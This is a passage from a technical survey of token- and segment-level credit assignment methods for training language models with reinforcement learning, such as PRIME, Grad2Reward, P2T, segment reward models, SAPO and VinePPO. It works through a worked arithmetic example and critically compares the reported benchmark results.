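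An implicit PRM is attractive in practice because it takes less computation. Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting step labels with Math-Shepherd's rollouts takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. They trained their implicit PRM on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, and it beat their own version of Math-Shepherd at best-of-n on MATH problems. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it further. But a PRM can do well at best-of-n by recognizing right answers, so this result is weak evidence that its rewards for single tokens are accurate.

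*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) identifies a related weakness. Training fits the score of the complete response, but the method is then used on unfinished text, where the loss doesn't directly measure its accuracy.

### PRIME

Cui and colleagues put implicit rewards into reinforcement learning with a method called PRIME. The policy and the reward model start as copies of the same model, and each round of training has five stages:

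1. The policy writes four responses to each prompt, and a program checks the results.
2. The program keeps prompts on which the policy succeeds neither too often nor too rarely.
3. The reward model and the reference model score every token.
4. The reward model learns from the new outcome labels.
5. The policy learns from the token rewards and the outcome rewards together.

The advantage of token t is

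A_t = Σ_{k≥t} γ^(k−t) (r_k − b) + (outcome − average outcome of the other responses)

Here b is a baseline computed from the token rewards of the other responses, and γ is a discount factor that can reduce the weight of later rewards.

The first sum includes every later token, so correct tokens before a mistake share its penalty, as in the step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*.

The reward model needs no extra rollouts, but it requires training a second model and scoring each response with a reference model. Because the labels come from responses the policy already generates, the reward model can be updated as the policy changes, which gives the policy less chance to exploit outdated scores. Cui and colleagues found these updates essential. A reward model first trained on extra rollouts gave worse results than a fresh copy of the starting model.

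The 7-billion-parameter model used to test PRIME averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks before training. After 240 training steps, it averaged 36.9% with outcome rewards alone and 41.0% with PRIME. PRIME also needed 2.5 times fewer samples to reach the same training reward. The 4.1-point difference between the two methods is the best measure of what the token rewards added. The headline gain of 15.1 points compares the final PRIME model, after 592 steps, with the starting model, so it includes improvement that outcome rewards alone would have produced.

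PRIME's benefit also varied by benchmark. At 240 steps, it led by 5 points on MATH problems and by 0.8 points on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, while the two methods tied at 20% on AIME 2024.

### Dividing an existing score by attribution

Attribution takes a score that a judge or PRM has already given and estimates how much each token contributed to it. One option that takes little compute is to use attention weights, which control how much a language model draws on each earlier token. A judge's attention weights show which tokens it used in producing the score, but a token can receive a lot of attention without changing the score, and the weights don't show whether the token raised or lowered it.

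Gradients come closer to measuring a token's effect on the score. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, e_t. The gradient of the score with respect to e_t shows how the score would change if the embedding moved slightly in any direction.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, use this method mainly for open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. A frozen copy of the initial policy acts as the judge. It reads the response and one criterion, then writes "True" or "False". The contribution of token t is

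b_t = g_t · e_t

where g_t is the gradient of the log probability of the judge's verdict. This approximates the change in that log probability if the token's embedding were replaced with zeros. A softmax function turns the contributions into positive shares that add up to 1, and each token receives its share of the judge's reward. One backward pass through the judge gives the contributions of all tokens to a verdict.

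The shares lose some information, because a token that made the judge less likely to write "True" still gets a positive, though smaller, share of a positive reward.

A token's position also affects its advantage, because the method sums the rewards from that token onwards and compares the sum with the average over all tokens in the group. Suppose every response earns a reward of 1, shared equally among its tokens. The sum is 1 at the first token and close to 0 at the last. The first half of each response gets a positive advantage and the second half a negative one, whatever the tokens are, whereas ordinary GRPO would make no update from this group.

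Even so, models trained with Grad2Reward did better than those trained with GRPO on the judge's overall reward. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 32.2 before training, 39.5 after GRPO, and 44.5 after Grad2Reward. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 45.5 to 47.8 with GRPO and to 51.1 with Grad2Reward.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tried assigning credit using only the size of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the judge was to a token, regardless of direction. This scored 38.7 or 38.0 on HealthBench, depending on how they measured size. Both scores are slightly below the 39.5 reported for GRPO in the main results, so the method didn't help on this test. Their comparison gives GRPO's score as 32.2, which makes both versions look like large improvements, but the main results list 32.2 as the untrained model's score.

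In mathematics, Grad2Reward matched or beat three PRM-based methods on five of six benchmarks. These results show less about token rewards because the comparison did not include a model trained on outcome rewards alone.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, apply attribution to the step scores of an existing PRM. They define a token's influence, I_i, as the change in the step's score when a "null" token replaces it. Testing every token separately would take one pass through the PRM per token, so they approximate all the influences at once:

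I_i ≈ gradient · (e_i − e_null)

This takes one forward and one backward pass. The method, called P2T, then computes each token's share of the total influence in its step, ignoring signs:

w_i = |I_i| / Σ_j |I_j|

token reward = R_s + η × w_i × R_s

R_s is the PRM's score for the step, and η is normally 0.5. Every token gets the full step reward plus an extra amount that depends on its share. The method then adds the GRPO advantage to this token reward.

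Suppose the PRM gives "8 + 5 = 12" a score of −1, and "12" has 60% of the influence while the other four tokens have 10% each. The reward for "12" is −1.3, and each of the others gets −1.05. Adding a GRPO advantage of −1 brings the totals to −2.3 and −2.05, so each correct token still gets a penalty 89% as large as the one for "12".

In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks was 48.0% with outcome rewards, 50.6% with step rewards added, and 53.8% with P2T. The token shares therefore raised accuracy by 3.2 points over step rewards from the same PRM.

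That is a large gain for such a small change. In a 30-token step, the extra amount changes the average token's reward by less than 2%. Accuracy also varied by only 0.6 points between η = 0.25 and η = 1. The result needs independent replication before anyone can be confident that better token credit caused the gain.

Other tests by Wu and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the shares measure a token's effect on correctness. Using the sign of the influence should help to separate helpful from harmful tokens, but it lowered accuracy from 53.8% to 52.6%. The choice of null token changed accuracy even more, although a token's real effect on the answer does not depend on that choice. Accuracy was 53.8% with a padding token, 51.4% with an all-zero embedding, and 50.3% with a token that marks the end of a response, slightly below the result without token shares.

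A more basic limit is that attribution explains the PRM's score, not the policy's success. Replacing "=" with a null token could garble the equation and change the score as much as replacing "12" would. If the PRM scores a step incorrectly, attribution divides that incorrect score among the tokens. P2T's accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 53.8% across three PRMs.

Wu and colleagues also compared P2T with PRIME, starting from the model Cui and colleagues used. They included SPRO, which gets its token rewards from the log ratio between the policy itself and a reference model.

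| Method | Average of six benchmarks (%) | CodeForces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.3 | 5.2 |
| GRPO | 33.5 | 28.6 |
| PRIME | 36.0 | 26.4 |
| SPRO | 38.4 | 29.4 |
| P2T | 40.7 | 32.3 |

PRIME again beat outcome rewards on average, though it did worse than GRPO on both coding benchmarks. P2T had the advantage of an existing PRM, which had been trained with information beyond the outcome labels that PRIME learns from.

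### Likelihood of a reference answer

If the trainer has a correct reference answer, the probability the model assigns to it can serve as a reward. The trainer appends the reference answer to the model's reasoning and computes the probability of that answer. Good reasoning should make the answer more likely. This works even when no program can check whether two answers are equivalent.

In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that simply adding up the log probabilities works badly for long answers. Most tokens in a reference answer are about equally likely after good and bad reasoning, and they obscure the few that differ. Earlier parts of the answer can also give away later parts. If the answer is "Lionel Messi", "Messi" is easy to predict after "Lionel", however poor the reasoning was.

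Their Reasoning Reflection Reward deals with both problems:

R3 = Σ_j w(σ_j) × [log π(y*_j | reasoning) − log π(y*_j | masked reasoning)]

y*_j is token j of the reference answer, and both probabilities also depend on the prompt and the earlier answer tokens. Subtracting the second term removes what the model could predict without the reasoning. The weight w increases with σ_j, the standard deviation of token j's log probability across a group of reasoning traces.

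The tokens in what Xu and colleagues call a token-level reward are those of the reference answer. Each reasoning trace gets one total reward, which GRPO applies equally to every token in the trace. The method measures the outcome in more detail but doesn't show which part of the reasoning produced it.

The weighting did help with revising paragraphs of scientific papers. GPT-4o compared a 14-billion-parameter model's revisions with its own and preferred the model's 43.8% of the time before training, 47.9% after training on a plain sum of log probabilities, and 51.8% after training with R3. The model also almost stopped reasoning when trained on the plain sum, with traces falling below 100 tokens. With R3, its traces grew from about 1,000 tokens to more than 2,500. A later version by Xu and colleagues adds pass-or-fail checks on the final answers.

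To credit the reasoning itself, a trainer can measure how much each token raises the log probability of the answer:

v_t = log p(y* | s_{t+1}) − log p(y* | s_t)

These gains add up to the total change between the prompt and the end of the reasoning. They resemble advantages, but the logarithm changes their relative size. Suppose the invented values for the pens response are the probabilities of the right answer. Step 3 lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.1, a gain of −1.9. If step 4 lowers it from 0.1 to 0.001, its gain is −4.6. Step 4 then gets more than twice the penalty of step 3, although step 3 made the mistake and step 4 only carried it forward.

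Computing v_t directly would mean testing the answer after every token. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, use Bayes' theorem to rewrite it as

v_t = log [p(a_t | s_t, y*) / p(a_t | s_t)]

This method compares the token's probability given the answer with its probability without the answer. One pass with the answer and one without are enough to score every token. In practice, the first probability comes from the same model with the answer added to its prompt, and nothing guarantees that probabilities obtained this way satisfy the theorem.

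A finding by Liu and colleagues suggests that the scores v_t don't measure progress towards a particular answer. The scores barely changed whether the prompt contained the correct answer, a random one, or only a statement that the answer had been provided. If v_t measured such progress, a random answer should favour different tokens from the correct one.

The signal can still be useful. Liu and colleagues used the version with no answer to choose tokens during generation, without training the model. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 40.8% to 56.7%, and responses were more than 15% shorter on average across the benchmarks. A likely explanation is that the prompt encourages more direct reasoning, which helps on many problems without revealing which tokens lead to the right answer on a given problem.

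Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, combine a likelihood reward for the whole response with a token-level adjustment. The adjustment is

log π_θ(a_t | prompt with answer, earlier tokens) − log π_ref(a_t | prompt, earlier tokens)

The first model is the current policy and the second is a frozen copy of the initial policy, so the difference reflects both the effect of seeing the answer and any change in the policy since training began. A token can score well simply because training has made it more common.

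Piao and Park standardize the adjustments within each response and limit extreme values. They then cap the adjustment at 10% of the response's advantage, so it can't reverse the advantage's sign. This takes two more forward passes per response than ordinary GRPO. The table shows average accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Mathematics and science (%) | General (%) |
|---|---|---|
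| None | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| Right-or-wrong outcome reward | 31.5 | 34.6 |
| Likelihood reward | 31.5 | 36.4 |
| Likelihood reward, unrestricted token adjustment | 31.9 | 34.3 |
| Full method | 34.0 | 37.0 |

Without the limits, the token adjustment made training unstable and lowered scores on general questions by two points. With them, it raised scores by 2.5 points in mathematics and science and by 0.7 on general questions. More than half of the gain in mathematics and science came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the difference was four problems out of 40.

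When Piao and Park set the maximum change to 5%, 20% or 40% instead, the general average was between 34.0% and 35.0%, worse than with no token adjustment. A 5% limit should behave much like no adjustment, so a fall of nearly two points suggests that results vary considerably between training runs and that the improvement from the full method could be partly chance.

Piao and Park acknowledge that the signal may pick up wording, formatting or hints that give the answer away, instead of measuring a token's causal contribution.

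### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation uses a stronger model as a teacher. The policy writes its own response, and the teacher reads it and gives a probability for each token in context. A common token reward is

r_t = log π_teacher(a_t | s_t) − log π(a_t | s_t)

The method needs one pass through the teacher per response and no answer key. It gives feedback on partial responses that the policy itself generates, whereas ordinary distillation trains a model to copy the teacher's text.

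The reward measures agreement with the teacher. Suppose the policy gives "12" a probability of 0.4 after "8 + 5 =", and the teacher gives it 0.001. The reward is −6.0, a strong and useful correction. Suppose the policy then starts the next sentence with "So", which it gave a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives "So" only 0.05 and "Therefore" a higher probability. The reward is −2.3, although this choice has no effect on the answer.

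The teacher's score for a token also depends on the preceding text. After "8 + 5 = 12", "$10.80" is a natural continuation, and the teacher may assign it a high probability. The token that commits the solution to a wrong answer can then get a good score.

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student but is given extra information, such as the correct answer or feedback on a failed attempt. Researchers developed several forms of this method in 2026. The token signals of Liu and colleagues and of Piao and Park are closely related to it. All of these signals, like implicit rewards, are the logarithm of the ratio of two models' probabilities.

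| Signal | Model on top | Model below | A high score means the token is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | Reward model trained on outcomes | Frozen reference | More typical of responses labelled correct |
| On-policy distillation | Separate teacher | Policy | More likely from the teacher |
| Self-distillation | Policy with extra information | Policy or reference without it | More likely once the model has the information |

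None of these ratios directly measures the change in the policy's success rate. Implicit rewards are at least trained on whether responses were correct. A teacher's preferences reflect correctness only to the extent that the teacher is right and its style doesn't skew the ratio. Self-distillation has the same limits and also depends on whether the model uses the information in its prompt.

### Giving more weight to uncertain tokens

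Entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token:

H_t = −Σ_a π(a | s_t) log π(a | s_t)

The entropy of the policy's next-token distribution is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and high when several are plausible. Selective weighting multiplies each token's advantage by a number that depends on this entropy. For example, a trainer might keep the advantage for the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy and set it to zero for the rest. This adds almost no computation because the policy already computes the probabilities.

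Piao and Park suggest restricting token adjustments to uncertain tokens, and they cite research that found much of the useful learning signal in such tokens. The argument is that reasoning branches at these tokens, where a different choice can lead to a different solution.

However, entropy doesn't measure quality. The sign of the update still comes from the outcome, so an uncertain but correct choice in a failed response is still penalized. Entropy can also be high only because of wording, as when a policy gives "So" and "Therefore" similar probabilities and either word would do. It can also be low at a mistake. If the policy gives "12" a probability of 0.95 after "8 + 5 =", selective weighting may discard the token that most needs correcting.

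## How should a solution be divided into segments?

A trainer can also use the policy's uncertainty to choose segment boundaries. Rewarding segments avoids scoring half-finished expressions, but a badly placed boundary can put correct work and a mistake in the same segment, so both get the same reward.

### Rules for drawing boundaries

The simplest rule is to cut at line breaks. This needs no model, but it depends on how the policy formats its text, and the policy can change the number of segments by starting new lines. Cutting at full stops has a similar weakness, and would also split the "$10.80" in the pens response. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a small model trained to find sentence boundaries, with punctuation rules only for very long sentences.

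Cutting a solution at a fixed interval, such as every 20 tokens, gives segments of equal length and requires a predictable amount of computation. But the cuts don't depend on the content, so they may separate "8 + 5 =" from "12" in one response and keep them together in another.

Uncertainty rules divide a solution where the policy could plausibly have continued in several ways. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang et al., 2025) starts a new segment at any token whose entropy exceeds a cutoff, usually 1.75. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Gao, Li et al., 2026) places boundaries at the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response. Segment Policy Optimization, an earlier method, ends a segment after a fixed number of low-probability tokens.

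An absolute entropy cutoff can miss important choices. A policy that splits its probability evenly between "12" and "13" has an entropy of only 0.69 nats, so it would never trigger a cutoff of 1.75. Uncertainty over wording alone can also produce useless cuts, which *RREDCoT* (2026) calls the "trap of synonyms". *RREDCoT* splits the text at newlines and then merges neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) combines markers with high-entropy tokens, but sets a minimum distance between cuts and moves each cut to the end of a sentence.

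*Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cuts a solution where a token-level reward changes sharply. If the token rewards are accurate, the boundaries can follow changes in quality. *Know When to Stop* (2026) places boundaries using changes in the model's intermediate answers. In StepWiser's experiments and in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the policy marks its own boundaries as it writes.

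### Two divisions of the pens solution

Suppose the policy is most uncertain just before "With the notebook", "12" and "After the discount", and the value stays at 0.7 until the policy writes "12". Cutting at line breaks and at these points both give four segments, but the two divisions assign credit differently.

| Line breaks | Advantage | Uncertain points | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pens make 4 packs. | +0.1 | 12 pens make 4 packs. 4 packs cost $8. | +0.2 |
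| 4 packs cost $8. | +0.1 | With the notebook, 8 + 5 = | 0 |
| With the notebook, 8 + 5 = 12. | −0.6 | 12. | −0.6 |
| After the discount, the total is $10.80. | −0.1 | After the discount, the total is $10.80. | −0.1 |

Both columns add up to −0.5. Splitting at line breaks penalizes the correct setup of the addition along with the wrong result, while the uncertainty rule puts the mistake in its own segment.

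As with selective weighting, that benefit disappears if the policy is confident in "12", because there may then be no boundary before it and the whole line shares the penalty again. If the next sentence is also predictable, the mistake and the discount calculation end up in one segment with an advantage of −0.7.

Li and colleagues express the general trade-off as an error formula:

error = Σ_k Σ_{t in segment k} (r_t − r_k)² + c²K

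Here r_t is a token's true reward, r_k is the reward its segment receives, K is the number of segments, and c² is the variance of the noise. The first term is the error from giving different tokens the same reward. The second term grows with the number of noisy estimates.

For example, suppose the five tokens of "8 + 5 = 12" have true rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and −0.6. Scoring them as one segment, with an average reward of −0.12, gives an error of 0.288 + c². Cutting just before "12" makes two segments and gives an error of 2c², while scoring every token separately gives 5c². The cut before "12" is therefore best unless c² exceeds 0.288, when a single segment is better.

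The noise term makes sense if each segment's reward is an average of token rewards with independent errors. Li and colleagues also allow a segment to take the reward of its last token. Every token in the segment then gets the error in that one reward, so longer segments don't reduce the noise, contrary to the formula.

### Learning segment scores from whole-response preferences

A reward model can learn to score segments even if people have only compared whole responses. Yin and colleagues start with a prompt x, a preferred response y^w and a rejected response y^l. Their method has four steps:

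1. A frozen language model divides both responses at high-entropy tokens.
2. The reward model gives each segment a score, r(s_t, a_t), where a_t is now a whole segment and s_t is the text before it.
3. The scores in each response are averaged: e(x, y) = (1/T) Σ_t r(s_t, a_t), where T is the number of segments.
4. Training adjusts the reward model so that the preferred response has the higher average.

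The last step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn a difference in scores into a probability:

P(y^w is preferred) = σ(e(x, y^w) − e(x, y^l))

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the preferred average is 0.8 and the rejected one is −0.2, the predicted probability is σ(1), or 0.73. Training then raises the preferred average and lowers the rejected one.

The loss has the same gradient with respect to every segment score in a response. In a preferred response with four segments, the loss falls by (1 − 0.73)/4, or about 0.07, for each unit increase in any one score. As with implicit rewards, the reward model can learn which parts matter only from many preferred and rejected responses.

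Preference labels therefore don't determine the scores of individual segments. Scores of +1, +1, −3 and −1 average −0.5, and so do −3, +1, +1 and −1, so both sets fit a preference label equally well. But the second set would give the lowest score to the first line of the pens response instead of the third.

Averaging also assumes that a response is about as good as its typical segment. This may suit conversation, but one wrong step can invalidate a proof, and in a solution with 150 segments, lowering one segment's score by 3 lowers the average by only 0.02. Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking at their data, and say that how scores are combined should depend on the task and dataset.

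### From segment scores to policy training

Yin and colleagues train the policy with PPO, which works better when rewards are on a consistent scale. Segment scores tend to vary with position, so the researchers fit separate lines for the mean and standard deviation:

Mean(p) = w_μ log p + b_μ

Std(p) = w_σ log p + b_σ

Each segment's score is normalized by subtracting the mean for its position p, expressed as a fraction of the response, and dividing by the standard deviation. The result is split equally among the segment's tokens, so a reward of −0.6 for a five-token segment becomes −0.12 per token.

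The table shows results for Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and a Llama 3 model (8 billion). AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a language-model judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for answer length.

| Unit of reward | Phi-3 AlpacaEval | Phi-3 Arena-Hard | Phi-3 GSM8K | Llama 3 AlpacaEval | Llama 3 Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
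| Before this training | 18.9 | 25.1 | 81.6 | 16.3 | 10.4 |
| Whole response | 27.1 | 31.3 | 77.8 | 21.2 | 18.7 |
| Sentence or clause | 25.6 | 32.8 | 84.1 | – | – |
| Token | 27.8 | 27.2 | 87.3 | 23.8 | 26.0 |
| Entropy-based segment | 31.1 | 34.0 | 86.7 | 25.1 | 30.4 |

Segment-level rewards gave the best results on both preference tests. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, token-level rewards scored slightly higher than segment-level rewards, and both beat whole-response rewards by about nine points. These scores are encouraging for reasoning, but the policy was trained on general prompts, and GSM8K was used to check for side effects. Yin and colleagues leave training on mathematics and code to future work.

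Normalization mattered as much as the unit of reward. Without it, the segment version's AlpacaEval score fell from 31.1 to 19.6. When normalization used one mean and standard deviation for all positions, the score was 17.3. Both are well below the 27.1 for an ordinary whole-response reward.

How rewards were spread over tokens affected answer length. Compared with sharing each reward equally among tokens, putting it all on one token produced longer answers and scored lower on AlpacaEval (26.0) but higher on Arena-Hard (39.1). Repeating the full reward on every token produced shorter answers and scored 26.3 on AlpacaEval and 23.0 on Arena-Hard. Equal sharing therefore scored best of the three on AlpacaEval but not on Arena-Hard.

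The reward model also had to suit the unit it scored. When Yin and colleagues used a whole-response reward model to score segments, the AlpacaEval score fell to 14.4, lower than before training. When they used the segment reward model to give only one total reward per response, the score was 27.2, about the same as with the ordinary whole-response model. This suggests the gain came from giving rewards during the response rather than from a better total reward.

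Segments that were too small also weakened the policy. An entropy cutoff of 1.5 gave worse results than cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25, which produced segments averaging about 10 to 22 tokens.

### A sentence's reward as a difference

A language model's output at the end of a sentence reflects all the text so far, so a score read from that point mixes the new sentence with everything before it. Qiu and colleagues separate them by subtraction:

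d_i = r(x, c_1, …, c_i) − r(x, c_1, …, c_{i−1})

Here c_i is the i-th sentence, r is the reward model's running score and d_i is the sentence's reward. If the running score were the policy's value, meaning its chance of reaching a correct answer, d_i would be the sentence's advantage, and the four lines about the pens would get +0.1, +0.1, −0.6 and −0.1. However, the reward model learns from preferences, and nothing in its training makes the running score equal that chance.

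Simply adding the differences would give the reward model no training signal about individual sentences. The intermediate scores cancel, so the sum is r(x, y) − r(x). The prompt's score r(x) is the same for both responses being compared, so it cancels too, leaving an ordinary whole-response model.

To avoid this, Qiu and colleagues use a weighted sum:

total score = Σ_i w_i d_i, with w_i = exp(q · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j)

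The vector q represents the whole response, and k_i represents the text up to the end of sentence i. Both come from the reward model, which learns to weight some sentences more than others. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The weighted total goes into the same Bradley–Terry loss that Yin and colleagues use.

For example, weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 would give the pens response a total of −0.41, compared with −0.125 under equal weights. The learned weights can make an important mistake count for more. But a different combination of weights and differences could also produce a total that fits the preferences.

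Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter segment-level reward model on about 64,000 pairs of responses. It scored 80.7% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, 2.7 points above the whole-response version. On the reasoning questions it scored 88.9%, 7.1 points above the whole-response version and 4.4 above the token-level version.

RewardBench uses only the total score, so its results don't show that the model located the errors. Yin et al. and Qiu et al. show colour-coded examples in which their models give sensible scores to parts of a response, but neither group compares those scores with labelled errors or rollouts.

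The policy experiments test more directly whether sentence rewards help. The figures below are win rates against the policy as it was before reinforcement learning, and the AlpacaEval figures are again adjusted for length.

| Reward used in training | 3B AlpacaEval | 3B Arena-Hard | 8B AlpacaEval | 8B Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response model, one total | 56.0 | 74.9 | 59.7 | 58.7 |
| Token model | 55.1 | 74.7 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
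| Response model, sentence differences | 57.9 | 48.8 | 65.0 | 61.4 |
| Sentence model, one total | 60.3 | 74.4 | 63.4 | 58.7 |
| Sentence model, sentence rewards | 60.3 | 76.0 | 71.5 | 63.0 |

With the larger policy, rewarding each sentence separately scored 8.1 points higher on AlpacaEval than adding the sentence rewards into one total. With the smaller policy, the two methods tied, so its gain over the response model came from a better total score. Token rewards scored highest on Arena-Hard by a narrow margin with the larger policy, but they also produced longer answers.

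The subtraction and the learned weights each helped a little. Removing the subtraction lowered the RewardBench score from 80.7% to 79.8%, and also replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered it to 78.1%.

The sentence splitter had a larger effect on the policy. In a separate comparison, the 3-billion-parameter policy had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval score of 65.9 with the smallest splitter and 58.8 with the one Qiu and colleagues chose. This 7.1-point difference is larger than the 4.3-point gap between the sentence and response models in the main results. Without the length adjustment, the policy scored lower with the smallest splitter (71.4) than with the chosen one (78.4).

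### Masking segments that disagree with the outcome

Li and colleagues use segment scores to decide which parts of a response to train on. Their reward model first scores each token. A new segment begins when the score moves clearly above or below a baseline. Small fluctuations stay within a neutral zone around the baseline and don't start new segments.

Training then ignores segments whose scores disagree with the judgement of the whole response, meaning low-scoring segments in a good response and high-scoring segments in a bad one. If the token scores for the pens response were accurate, training would still penalize "12", but it would neither penalize nor reward steps 1 and 2, which are correct.

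This reward model needs more than whole-response preferences, so Li and colleagues trained it on PRM800K's human step labels and on sentence-level scores they added to HelpSteer, a dataset of general instructions. They tested the masks on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO, direct preference optimization (DPO), and rejection sampling. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and rejection sampling trains on selected good responses.

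| Method | 12-benchmark average, no mask (%) | With mask (%) | GSM8K, no mask (%) | With mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 80.3 | 81.1 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| PPO | 79.2 | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.3 |
| Rejection sampling | 78.6 | 80.5 | 84.5 | 88.0 |

Masks improved every average in the table, by 1.3 points overall. But the starting model scored 88.4% on GSM8K, and all three methods lowered that score when used without masks. On this test, the masks mostly prevented that drop, and only masked DPO scored clearly above the starting model.

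Li and colleagues also report a gain of about 10 points in win rate when annotators and GPT-4 compared responses. Their experiments compare each method with and without masks, but they did not train a token-level version, so their claim that adaptive segments are better than single tokens is based on the error formula.

### Segment-level learning from correct answers

The method of Gao and colleagues, SAPO, gets its only reward from the final answer. A value network predicts the chance of success at each boundary. Write δ_m for the change in value over segment m, with the outcome reward added at the last segment. SAPO then computes one advantage per segment:

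A_m = δ_m + λδ_{m+1} + λ²δ_{m+2} + …

Later changes also count, and λ controls how quickly their weight falls. All tokens in the segment receive A_m.

With λ = 0.99, the setting Gao and colleagues used for geometry, the pens steps would have advantages of about −0.49, −0.59, −0.70 and −0.10. SAPO would therefore penalize the first two steps even if the value network's estimates correctly showed that they helped. A smaller λ would keep more of the credit within each segment, but the result would depend more on the value network's accuracy.

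SAPO also changes how PPO limits updates. PPO uses the ratio of each token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, while SAPO uses the geometric mean of these ratios across a segment. If training makes every token in a 30-token segment 2% more likely, multiplying the ratios gives 1.81, but their geometric mean is 1.02. Long segments therefore don't reach the limit just because they contain more tokens. Using this mean instead of separate token ratios raised accuracy on Geo3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, from 47.9% to 52.8%.

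Across six visual reasoning benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.9% before training, 42.4% with PPO, 46.0% with GRPO and 46.9% with SAPO. The comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of segments, because PPO used λ = 0.95 for each token. A change in value 100 tokens later has a weight of about 0.006 under PPO, but about 0.74 under SAPO if those tokens form 30 segments. PPO with λ = 0.99 and a pretrained value network averaged 44.2%.

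SAPO also led on text-only mathematics. With DeepSeekMath-7B, it scored 9.4 points above GRPO on GSM8K, but Gao and colleagues took the baseline results from earlier papers.

They also trained the 7-billion-parameter visual model with four boundary rules.

| Boundaries | Geo3K (%) | LogicVista (%) | MathVerse (%) | Average of four broader tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.6 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 71.2 |
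| Newlines | 41.6 | 46.1 | 42.1 | 71.3 |
| Steps requested in the prompt | 41.6 | 48.1 | 42.8 | 71.8 |
| Fixed count of low-probability tokens | 44.4 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 71.3 |
| High-entropy tokens | 52.8 | 47.3 | 45.8 | 72.4 |

High-entropy boundaries did clearly better than newlines or prompted steps on Geo3K, the source of the training problems. Their advantage was small on the other benchmarks, except LogicVista, where prompted steps did better. Training with newlines or prompted steps made the model slightly worse on Geo3K, so part of the gap there may reflect unstable training.

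Gao and colleagues argue that high-entropy tokens mark decision points, because large changes in predicted value are more common there. But those predictions come from the network being trained, so the evidence doesn't show that the policy's actual success rate changes at the same tokens. Comparing the success rates of rollouts started before and after a sample of boundaries would test this directly.

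The comparison also leaves out a fixed token budget. If 30% of tokens are boundaries, the average segment is about 3.3 tokens long, much shorter than a typical line or reasoning step. The gain may come from the short segments rather than from where the boundaries are placed. Testing a fixed or random rule with the same average segment length would help separate these two explanations.

All these experiments used responses that are short by current standards, with limits of 512 tokens for Qiu and colleagues, 1,024 for Yin and colleagues, and 2,048 for the geometry experiments of Gao and colleagues. At 3.3 tokens per segment, a 20,000-token trace would have about 6,000 segments. A value network can score all the segment boundaries in one pass, but rollouts cannot.

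## Can a segment's contribution be measured by sampling new continuations?

A trainer can measure a segment's advantage directly, without a value network or reward model. The policy writes several rollouts from the text before the segment and several more from the text after it, and a program checks their final answers. The difference between the two success rates is an estimate of the segment's advantage. (Rollouts can also provide labels for training a PRM, but here they go straight into the policy update.)

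Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts from the end of step 2 of the pens response and six succeed. It writes eight more from the end of step 3 and one succeeds. The estimated advantage of step 3 is 0.125 − 0.75 = −0.625, close to the true value of −0.6. The standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3/8 + 0.1 × 0.9/8) = 0.19

The true drop is about three standard errors, so the estimate would be zero or higher only about once in 200 attempts. Step 2's gain of 0.1 is smaller than its standard error, so its estimate is negative about one time in four, and training then penalizes a helpful step.

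An error in the estimated value at a boundary also affects the steps on both sides of it. If seven of the eight rollouts after step 2 happen to succeed, the estimated value there is 0.875 instead of the true 0.7. Step 2 then gets 0.175 too much credit and step 3 gets 0.175 too little. These errors are random, so they average out over many responses, whereas a trained value network's errors can repeat.

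### VinePPO

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, kept PPO's training procedure but replaced its value network with rollouts. At the start of each reasoning step, the current policy writes K rollouts, and their average reward, V̂(s_t), takes the place of the true value in the usual advantage formula:

Â_t = r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

The discount γ is 1, and every token in a step gets the same advantage. The policy doesn't train on the extra rollouts, which serve only to estimate values.

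Zhang's survey instead defines VinePPO's advantage as the outcome of the whole response minus V̂(s_t). Both versions are correct on average, but they give different advantages to the steps of a single response. With exact values, the original formula gives the four pens steps +0.1, +0.1, −0.6 and −0.1. The survey's formula gives −0.5, −0.6, −0.7 and −0.1, which penalizes the two correct steps for the mistake.

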